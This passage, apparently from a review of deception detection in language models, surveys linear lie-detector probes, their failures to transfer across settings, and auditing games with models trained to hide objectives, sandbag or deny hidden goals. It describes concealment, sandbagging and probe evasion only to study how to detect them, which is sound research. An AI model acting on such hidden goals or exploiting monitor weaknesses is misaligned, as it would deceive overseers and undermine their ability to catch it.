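where μ is the average activation for that kind of statement. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds, while t_P separates them in opposite ways. A probe's score, apart from a constant, is τ(θ·t_G + p θ·t_P). Suppose that θ·t_G = 1 and θ·t_P = 2. True affirmative statements score 3 and false ones −3, so the probe looks perfect. But true negated statements score −1 and false ones 1, so it gets all of those wrong.

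Training on both affirmative and negated statements pushes the probe towards t_G, the general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues reported that a classifier built this way distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and was about as accurate on lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios.

### Correct answers to different kinds of question

Switching to a new task changes the input much more than negation, which changes a single word. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Such a probe detects mistakes rather than lies, because a model that answers wrongly may not have the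 right answer anywhere in its activations.

Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the others, but in most other cases, a probe tested on a new dataset performed substantially worse than one trained on that dataset. Training on all six other datasets did not solve the problem, and neither did replacing the linear probe with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them.

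The title uses the word "orthogonal" loosely to describe the probes' directions, which mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5. Two random directions in the main model's 3,584-dimensional activation space usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a value well below 0.5 could still reflect some shared structure.

Pairs of probes with more similar directions also transferred better (correlation 0.59), and this similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. The reported p-value of 0.00004 matches a standard test that treats the 42 pairs of training and test data as independent, but all 42 come from the same seven datasets. The evidence that similar directions explain transfer is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests, though the observed transfer failures don't depend on that explanation.

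### From instructed dishonesty to strategic deception

A drawback of using a truth probe to detect deception is that it would also flag honest mistakes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a probe on the intention to deceive. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers supply the same reply in both cases, such as a fact about blue whales. They discard the last five tokens so that the activations come from before the point where the reply becomes true or false. The probe then predicts from these activations which instruction the model received.

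Considering how little this training data resembles real deception, the probe did remarkably well. In Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues then used the same pair of instructions to train a probe for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.69, with large differences between datasets:

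| Study and model | Training set | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Facts after honest or deceptive instructions | Insider trading, sandbagging | Above 0.96 |
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | The same | Convincing a user of a claim | 0.98 |
| | The same | Writing disinformation | 0.84 |
| | The same | Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.57 |
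| | The same | Sandbagging | 0.52 |
| | The same | Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.37 |
| | 80% of one deception dataset | The other 20% | At least 0.99 on nine of ten |

The last row shows that testing a probe on held-back items from its own training dataset can be misleading. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset were nearly perfect on nine of the ten datasets, while the transferred probe did no better than guessing on sandbagging. The two sandbagging results come from different models, each of which produced its own responses, so we can't tell whether the probe's training data, the model or the responses explain the difference.

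With 84 honest and 125 deceptive responses, the score of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the probe's tendency to rank honest responses as more deceptive is not just noise. In one honest response, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. It gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

Different instructions worked better on different datasets, but one of those datasets, AI Liar, has only 54 responses. It was one of three that Natarajan and colleagues used to select their best all-round probe. If the 54 include the 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses used for the selection, only two of each were left for testing. That gives four pairs of one honest and one deceptive response to compare, so the AUROC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, unless there are ties.

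To check whether the best probe for a given dataset was a lucky pick, researchers chose it using half of the data and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between instructions are therefore partly real, but the best probe on one sample is often not the best on another.

### Eight probes and fifteen personas

Role-play is a harder test because a model may state falsehoods that fit its character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) directly compared eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave three models short prompts for 15 personas, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and asked yes-or-no questions that each persona would get wrong. They kept the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly in character. Each model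 gave two answers per question, for a total of 8,916 responses.

In the first test, six of the eight probes scored between 0.63 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, and five of those scored at least 0.86. But each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every false one after a persona prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. In the second test, the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt.

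| Training set | Llama 3.3, separate prompts | Llama 3.3, shared prompt | Gemma 3, shared prompt | Gemma 4, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, half of them negated | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
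| Honest and deceptive answers, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

*All figures are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones, averaged over the 15 personas.*

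Most of the probes did worse on Llama with the shared prompt, and two fell from at least 0.86 to below 0.5. The probe made from "Are you a helpful AI?" ranked answers almost backwards in Gemma 3 but did well in Gemma 4, so a researcher who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Placing a true answer after a persona prompt creates text that the model would probably not have written, which might make any probe less reliable. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The average AUROC across all the probes they tested was then 0.80, compared with 0.68 after the persona prompt, so unnatural text doesn't fully explain the lower score.

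One probe, trained on by far the largest dataset (nearly 130,000 responses), scored at least 0.90 with the shared prompt in all three models. But it failed a different test on Llama, in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The probe's AUROC on this test was 0.03, and six of the other seven probes also scored below 0.5.

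Whether the role-play results count as failures depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Natarajan and colleagues criticise probes that flag harmless role-play. Someone looking for an intention to deceive might not want a probe to flag a role-played flat-earther. But several of these probes tended to give the true answer a worse score than the false one, which seems like a failure even for that purpose.

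### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. To raise an alarm, a monitor needs a threshold, and the threshold can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose false statements score between 0 and 4 in the training data and true ones between 5 and 9, so the researcher sets the threshold at 4.5. If every score is 5 points higher on new data, the ranking is still perfect and the AUROC is 1. But every statement is now above the threshold, so the probe classifies all of them as true.

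Azaria and Mitchell saw a milder version of this when they tested their probes on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. With activations from the last layer, the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 62%, because the probe classified too many sentences as true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Choosing a new threshold this way requires labelled examples from the new setting, which a company may not have.

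When a probe is used on a task that its training data did not include, its error rate can be far from what the researcher intended. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on such a task. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold lowered the average to 9%. However, the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers, down from 52%, because a stricter threshold does not make a probe better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

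A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use software tools under pressure. A probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 57% of the deceptive ones and has a false alarm rate of 2% would raise about 57 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones. It could still help the company decide which responses to check first.

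If the AUROC is below 0.5, no threshold will help. Reversing the scores would work, but the researcher would have to know in advance that the probe will be backwards in the new setting. On Llama, the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.20 with separate prompts and 0.66 with the shared one, even though its developers had already reversed its direction because this worked better in their tests.

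### Other kinds of deception

A truth probe that detects false statements can also work as intended and still miss deception, because a model can mislead people without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can do this reliably.

Models may also lie for different reasons. In *Did You Lie*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors, including the "Did you lie?" probe and the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They tested them first on models prompted to lie, and then on 13 models they had deliberately trained to have a hidden belief. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, according to a summary by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. On the models with hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse.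 Cooney and colleagues conclude that existing detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying.

The problem extends beyond linear probes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to detect lies, but on unfamiliar kinds of data these barely beat models that were only prompted to do the task.

These studies show that a probe can be nearly perfect on its own dataset and still fail to detect lies in other settings. We can't use them to estimate how often probes fail in practice, because the probes and test sets weren't random samples and researchers designed some of the tests to expose weaknesses. Some probes do transfer, such as those trained on number comparisons that also worked on Spanish translations. When a probe fails on new data, this shows that its particular direction doesn't work there. Another direction in the same activations might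 work on both datasets, or the model might represent the two kinds of truth separately, and we can't determine which from the failure alone.

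## Is failed transfer due to the training data or to the model?

A model may have no general representation of truth, only separate ones for, say, geography and flattery. A probe trained on one kind of statement would then fail on others, however carefully researchers chose the examples. Or the model may have a general representation that training did not isolate because the probe's training data were too narrow. Better training data could then produce a probe that works even in settings the data don't cover.

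### Labels that always agree

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements, and every prompt asks the model to tell the truth. Each statement is either true or false, and it is either what the prompt asks for or not:

| | What the prompt asks for | Not what the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 500 examples | None |
| False statement | None | 500 examples |

A probe that detects truth would get a perfect score on these examples, and so would a probe that detects whether the model is following its instructions. Held-out examples of the same kind can't distinguish the two probes, no matter how many there are. The probes disagree only in the two empty cells, where the model is told to lie. There, the instruction-following probe would rank every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC as a truth detector would be 0.

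Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created this situation with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change every time, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals in every test.

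At the model's last layer, a probe trained on ally games to predict the secret bit had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival games across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of game scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, though the first score alone could have suggested that the model no longer represented it.

In ally games, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so training a probe to predict either one produces the same probe. In rival games they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the model is supposed to give.

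The ambiguous data don't determine which of the two a probe will follow. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally games scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival games. Jayabahu also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been told to deceive rivals, under different system prompts. Under one prompt, two probes classified held-out ally games perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival games.

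The probe trained on both kinds of game had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size. More ally games could not have resolved the ambiguity, though, because the two labels match in all of them. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. In a harder version, where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of game still reached 1.000, but only at deeper layers. None of the models tested on this version deceived rivals reliably.

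### Retraining where the old probe failed

A simple check is to train a new probe on the dataset where the old one failed. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, such as denying knowledge of a user's gender. In one comparison, they followed each response with a question about whether it was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and read the activations at the end. A probe trained on other data averaged an AUROC of 0.41, while probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

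More complex probes did not transfer better on average. A probe that could use interactions between the entries of an activation scored 0.42, compared with 0.47 for a linear probe.

In each dataset, something in the activations separates lies from honest answers. But it could be something different each time, or even a quirk of the dataset unrelated to lying, so this result doesn't show whether transfer fails because of the training data or the model.

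Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide better evidence that the training data can be at fault. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception and tested it on other datasets. They then found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most (the principal components) and retrained the probe on only 8 to 15 of them. The training labels still came from the role-play data, but Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from each new dataset to choose the components.

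This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.93 on reports about insider trading, and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on these datasets scored 0.94 and 0.87. The role-play data therefore contained nearly enough information to find a direction that transfers, but ordinary training mixed that direction with others that work only for role-play.

However, each new dataset needed its own selection of components, and only five were selected for more than one dataset. The results don't show that a single direction works for all of them. The method also requires labelled examples of the new kind of deception. When a language model chose the components instead, using only the role-play texts that activated each one most and least, the probe scored 0.88 on insider trading but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

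### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that each explanation is partly right. In their view, some of a model's directions track truth in many domains, some in only a few, and some in just one.

They tested this on five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Each type had about 1,200 statements, except ethical judgements, which had 4,000. They also created two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic lies, the model abandons its own answer to a science question because a user with impressive credentials prefers another. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violate the user's expectations and count as lies.

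In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, a probe trained on any one of the five types of statement worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. However, a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. The pattern of transfer was similar in Llama-3.1-8B.

The expectation-inverted dataset fills the two empty cells in the table above. Its labels mark whether a response follows the prompt, so a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 and a probe for following the prompt should score close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes measured neither cleanly. The jointly trained probe can't be measuring literal truth either, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary conversations and do the opposite when the user has asked for dishonesty.

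To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared each probe's direction w_A with the direction w_B of a probe trained on the test dataset. They used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. An ordinary cosine gives all 8,192 dimensions equal weight, although the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions.

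For example, suppose two dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. The probes give similar scores because their weights differ only on the second dimension, which hardly varies.

The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This may be why Azizian and colleagues, who used the ordinary cosine, found only a moderate relationship between the similarity of directions and transfer.

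The close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is almost perfect on that data, another whose scores correlate with it will also do well. Calculating the cosine also requires a probe trained on labelled test examples, so it can help explain a failure but can't predict one before those labels exist.

The model also affects transfer. Probes trained on four of the five types of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. These probes used a different penalty on their weights from the ones that scored about 0.55. The probes for both versions were trained on the same kinds of statement, so the narrowness of the data can't explain the difference. The Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with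 the stronger penalty.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses these directions when it answers factual questions. They added each direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one domain multiplied this ratio by about 1.05 on average, while the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. These effects are small, and a test of factual questions favours directions from factual datasets. Still, the general direction, which was best at detecting falsehoods in all domains, did not make the model more accurate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception does not always come with success at controlling it.

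### What does joint training prove?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a combination of domain-specific ones. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose activations have three entries, and the model represents truth differently in each of three domains:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 1 if true, −1 if false | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 if true, −1 if false | 0 |
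| Flattery | 0 | 0 | 1 if true, −1 if false |

A probe trained on geography uses only entry 1 and is no better than guessing on arithmetic. A probe trained on both geography and arithmetic sums entries 1 and 2 and classifies both domains perfectly. A single direction therefore works for both domains, even though the model has no shared representation of truth. The combined probe is no better than guessing on flattery.

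Good results after joint training therefore show that one direction can work for all the domains in the training data, but they don't guarantee that it will work in a new domain. Probes trained on single datasets may also all fail to transfer even though a general direction exists. In Bürger and colleagues' account of negated statements, this happens because each probe mixes the general direction with one that depends on the wording.

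A better test of generality is to leave whole kinds of data out of the training set. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers covering 17 tasks. They trained probes on 14 tasks and tested them on the other three, which were answering questions from memory, completing sentences and summarising.

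For LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on the datasets from the three test tasks. Training on 14 tasks raised accuracy on the test tasks to about 70%. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. These results suggest that narrow training data cause much of the failure. But accuracy rose to 79% when the training data also included examples from the test datasets, so the 14 tasks still lacked some information useful for the test tasks.

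Jayabahu's game provides a clearer example of failed transfer. Probes trained on both ally and rival games scored 1.000 when the prompt stated the secret bit. The same probes scored as low as 0.282 when a model had to infer the bit, although probes retrained on that version reached 1.000. Training on all four cells of the table resolved one ambiguity but did not produce a probe that still worked when the bit had to be inferred.

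### More examples or more kinds of example?

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger training set, FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Each label records whether the model's last reply contains something the model believes to be false. In the training data, the transcript or common knowledge is enough to determine this.

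About three quarters of the transcripts come from 19 families that add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. In one family, for example, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the researchers supply the reply:

| | Reply: "Yes" | Reply: "No" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer honest | Truth | Lie |
| First answer deceptive | Lie | Truth |

All four cells contain examples, so neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word "Yes" is enough to predict the label.

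The researchers tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task for a user while secretly working on another. They trained four kinds of probe on three large models, using between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts. Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to the full 152,980 raised AUROC for all 12 combinations of probe and model, and nine of these increases were statistically significant.

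Most of these gains were 0.026 or less. The exception was a gain of 0.175 for one probe on Kimi K3, but the team drew only one sample of 39,000 for that model, so part of that gain may be luck.

These training sets all drew equally on the 28 families, so only the number of examples varied. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-397B, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes, varying the number of families while keeping the number of examples fixed. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a significant gain from more families and one showed a significant loss. All but one of the gains occurred with 6,000 examples, and more than half of those were over training on a single family. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

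This result may not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that diversity matters more than size, because the two studies varied different things. No family in FIBS has more than about 7,500 usable examples, so the researchers could not test whether 39,000 examples from one family would work as well as 39,000 from fourteen. Nineteen of the 28 families share a format, so the full set may cover far fewer than 28 kinds of situation.

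Even a single family can remove some ambiguities, as the table of replies shows. Adding examples from a family also adds new conversations, so it brings more variety than refilling a template's slots. The probes on SHADE-Arena read the agent's activations after a yes-or-no question about its behaviour, so the test resembled most of the training data in this respect.

More expressive probes helped less consistently than more data. On Qwen3.5-397B, the simplest probe had about 25,000 parameters and the largest had 7.3 million. On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.98, while the two that read a single token scored 0.89 (the linear probe) and 0.94 (a more complex one). Some of the advantage may therefore come from reading activations from more tokens rather than from having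 more parameters.

### Hidden goals

Some lies can't be identified from the transcript, because two models can both deny promoting a company when only one of them is lying. To test such cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues' study, in which existing detectors had done poorly. The probes had to distinguish each model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of other goals.

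Each model needed its own probe, trained on that model's activations while it read the FIBS transcripts. The largest probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that secretly assume the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately answers maths questions wrongly in English. Its median score was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe. A baseline that used only the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying the lie also reached 0.91.

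On the seven shared models, with somewhat different test questions, the largest probe had a median of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe. Linear probes that read a single layer and were trained on the same new data, FIBS, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The more expressive probe therefore accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 improvement. The rest comes, in unknown proportions, from the training data and from differences in the questions, the base models and the way the probes read the activations.

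The low score on the maths model could again be due to the probe or the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal unless something reminds it. When the previous turn included one of the model's deliberately wrong answers, the probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the wrong answer could also have given the probe direct evidence of deception.

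They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the original denials, without the reminder, it scored 0.80 on the maths model. It also scored 0.99 on the model that assumes the user is a woman, where the probe scored 0.81. The information was therefore available in the model, but the probe may have lacked some of it because it reads fewer layers and tokens than the oracle.

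### What should a probe builder vary first?

The builder should first vary the kind of situation in the training data. Before collecting more examples, the builder should list everything else that could predict the labels as accurately as truth does, such as the instructions, the persona, the format or a particular word. The training data should then include examples where each of these predicts the wrong label.

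Changing only the subject of the statements is unlikely to be enough. Natarajan and colleagues tried 11 alternative sets of facts, ranging from simple comparisons to chains of several inferences. The choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in their probes' performance, so the choice of facts can have explained at most 29%.

Adding more examples is worthwhile once the data cover several kinds of situation, especially for large probes. Liu and colleagues' linear probes needed only about 10 examples per dataset, while the probes trained on FIBS were still improving at 153,000 examples.

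The builder should also keep at least one kind of situation out of training and test on it. If the probe fails there, training a new probe on examples of that situation can show whether the activations contain usable information. If they do, the builder can add those examples to the training set, but will then need to hold out a different kind of situation for the next test.

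## What can an audit of one planted model by a few teams show?

In an alignment audit, researchers investigate whether a model has goals or behaviours that its developer didn't intend. To test their auditing methods against a known answer, researchers deliberately train a model to have a hidden behaviour. Many papers call this kind of planted model a "model organism". In an auditing game, one group trains the model, and other groups, who know nothing about the training, try to find the hidden behaviour.

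An auditing game has at least two sample sizes: the number of auditing teams and the number of planted models. The best-known game had four teams and one planted model.

### One model and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran this game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues generated documents about a fictional study that found 52 errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude on these documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it to hide this objective.

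Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 came from the fictional material. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers. One odd behaviour was ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this behaviour to the reward-model errors and list over 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
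|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | An SAE feature led to the fictional documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | Odd behaviours led to the SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Keyword searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs. On the first morning, a member working from New York found the fictional documents within 90 minutes, before most of the Californian members had woken up. The organisers then split the team, putting this researcher and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1 and everyone else in Team 2.

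The split makes the time of 1.5 hours hard to interpret. Even among equally skilled people, someone will finish first by luck, and separating that person from the others afterwards will always produce one fast team and one slower team. Team 2 still found the documents by its own route, so SAEs led to the documents twice.

### What can four teams establish?

Three of the four teams succeeded. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%, wider than the Wilson interval of 30% to 95%. If the true rate were at the lower end of the exact interval, three or more of four teams would succeed only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would succeed only 2.5% of the time. Unlike the Wilson interval, the exact interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that rate is. Without the split, the result would have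 been two successes in three, with an exact interval of 9% to 99%.

All three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one team without it failed. We can test whether access helped by calculating how often this pattern would occur by chance. If access made no difference, the single failure would be equally likely to fall on any of the four teams, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. With three teams in one group and one in the other, no result could have given a smaller p-value.

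Equal groups would have been better. If k teams have data and all succeed, while k teams have none and all fail, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 / C(2k, k),

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k teams out of 2k. Three teams against three gives 2/20 = 0.10, and four against four gives 2/70 ≈ 0.03. So even a perfect separation needs eight teams to be statistically significant, and real differences are rarely perfect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 40%, researchers would need about 20 teams in each group.

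More teams would not have been enough without random assignment, because Team 4 differed from the others in more than its access. Its members came from outside Anthropic, which ran the game and trained the model. It also had one day for the second part of the game instead of the planned two. The teams varied in size and background too. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether Team 4 failed because of its access, its skills or its luck.

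How the teams investigated the model is more informative than the p-value. Team 3 had the model's weights but succeeded without using them, so the weights were not necessary. All three successful teams found the model's secret through the fictional documents, which Team 4 did not have. This is good evidence that the data mattered in this game, but weaker evidence about other audits, because the documents stated the secret outright. Marks and colleagues point out that the objectives of real models may never appear explicitly in their training data.

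The game provides little evidence about whether SAEs help. Both teams with SAEs succeeded, but Team 3 also succeeded without them, and its time of six hours was between theirs. Marks and colleagues later took the sentence that had led Team 1 to the SAE feature and searched the data for documents with a similar meaning. One of the fictional documents was the 20th result, whereas Team 1 had looked through almost 200 features before reaching the right one. The search used a small public model and no access to Claude, so a method that needs far fewer resources could have replaced the SAE.

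SAEs worked in some cases where the search failed. For example, features active on a conversation in which Claude put chocolate in a recipe could lead researchers to the fictional documents, even though the conversation didn't resemble them. But they already knew the answer when they tried this, and an auditor who didn't might not have noticed the right feature.

The game shows that some outcomes are possible. Auditors with training data can uncover a hidden objective in at least one model that conceals it, and an SAE can lead them to it. A team can also spend over 70 hours prompting a model and miss its objective, even though Team 3 got strong clues from prompts alone. The game can't show that audits succeed 75% of the time or that SAEs make them faster. Marks and colleagues agree that their sample is too small for strong claims about which methods work better.

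### Five models and one team

Every team in that game investigated a model with a hidden problem, so the game could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models. In its final game, which involved the UK's AISI, two of the five models were sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and three were benign. One team of auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase and another 80 for the second, when it could also train the models.

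In the first phase, the team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly suspected all three benign ones. In the second phase, it classified two correctly, having changed two verdicts from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Taylor and colleagues describe both scores as worse than chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get 2.5 right on average, but one or none 19% of the time and two or fewer half the time, so both scores are compatible with guessing. They are also compatible with a method that is usually right, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.5% to 72% for one success in five and 5% to 85% for two in five.

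Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the five verdicts were independent. The same people reached all five using the same methods, so one mistaken assumption could have made several of them wrong. The two phases also can't be counted as ten independent verdicts, because the team and the models stayed the same.

Taylor and colleagues state that they can't estimate detection rates or offer statistical guarantees with one team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game. They can't repeat the game with the same auditors, because the auditors now know the answers. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

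The rules and the time limit also affected the result. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model, which probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence. The team ran out of time before training one of the benign models, and later analysis suggests that training it would have cleared it of suspicion. After the game, the researchers tried SAEs and other methods, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

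A single game is enough to show that a team of specialists can fail at this task and wrongly flag models with nothing planted in them. Researchers would need many more teams and models to learn how often this happens.

### Fifty-six models and one AI auditor

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts without any memory of the last. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, either by ordinary fine-tuning on answers that concealed it or by KTO, which also penalised answers that revealed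 it.

The agent could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many AI-written texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages in many AI-written situations | 53.2% |
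| Supplying the start of the model's answer to many AI-written prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

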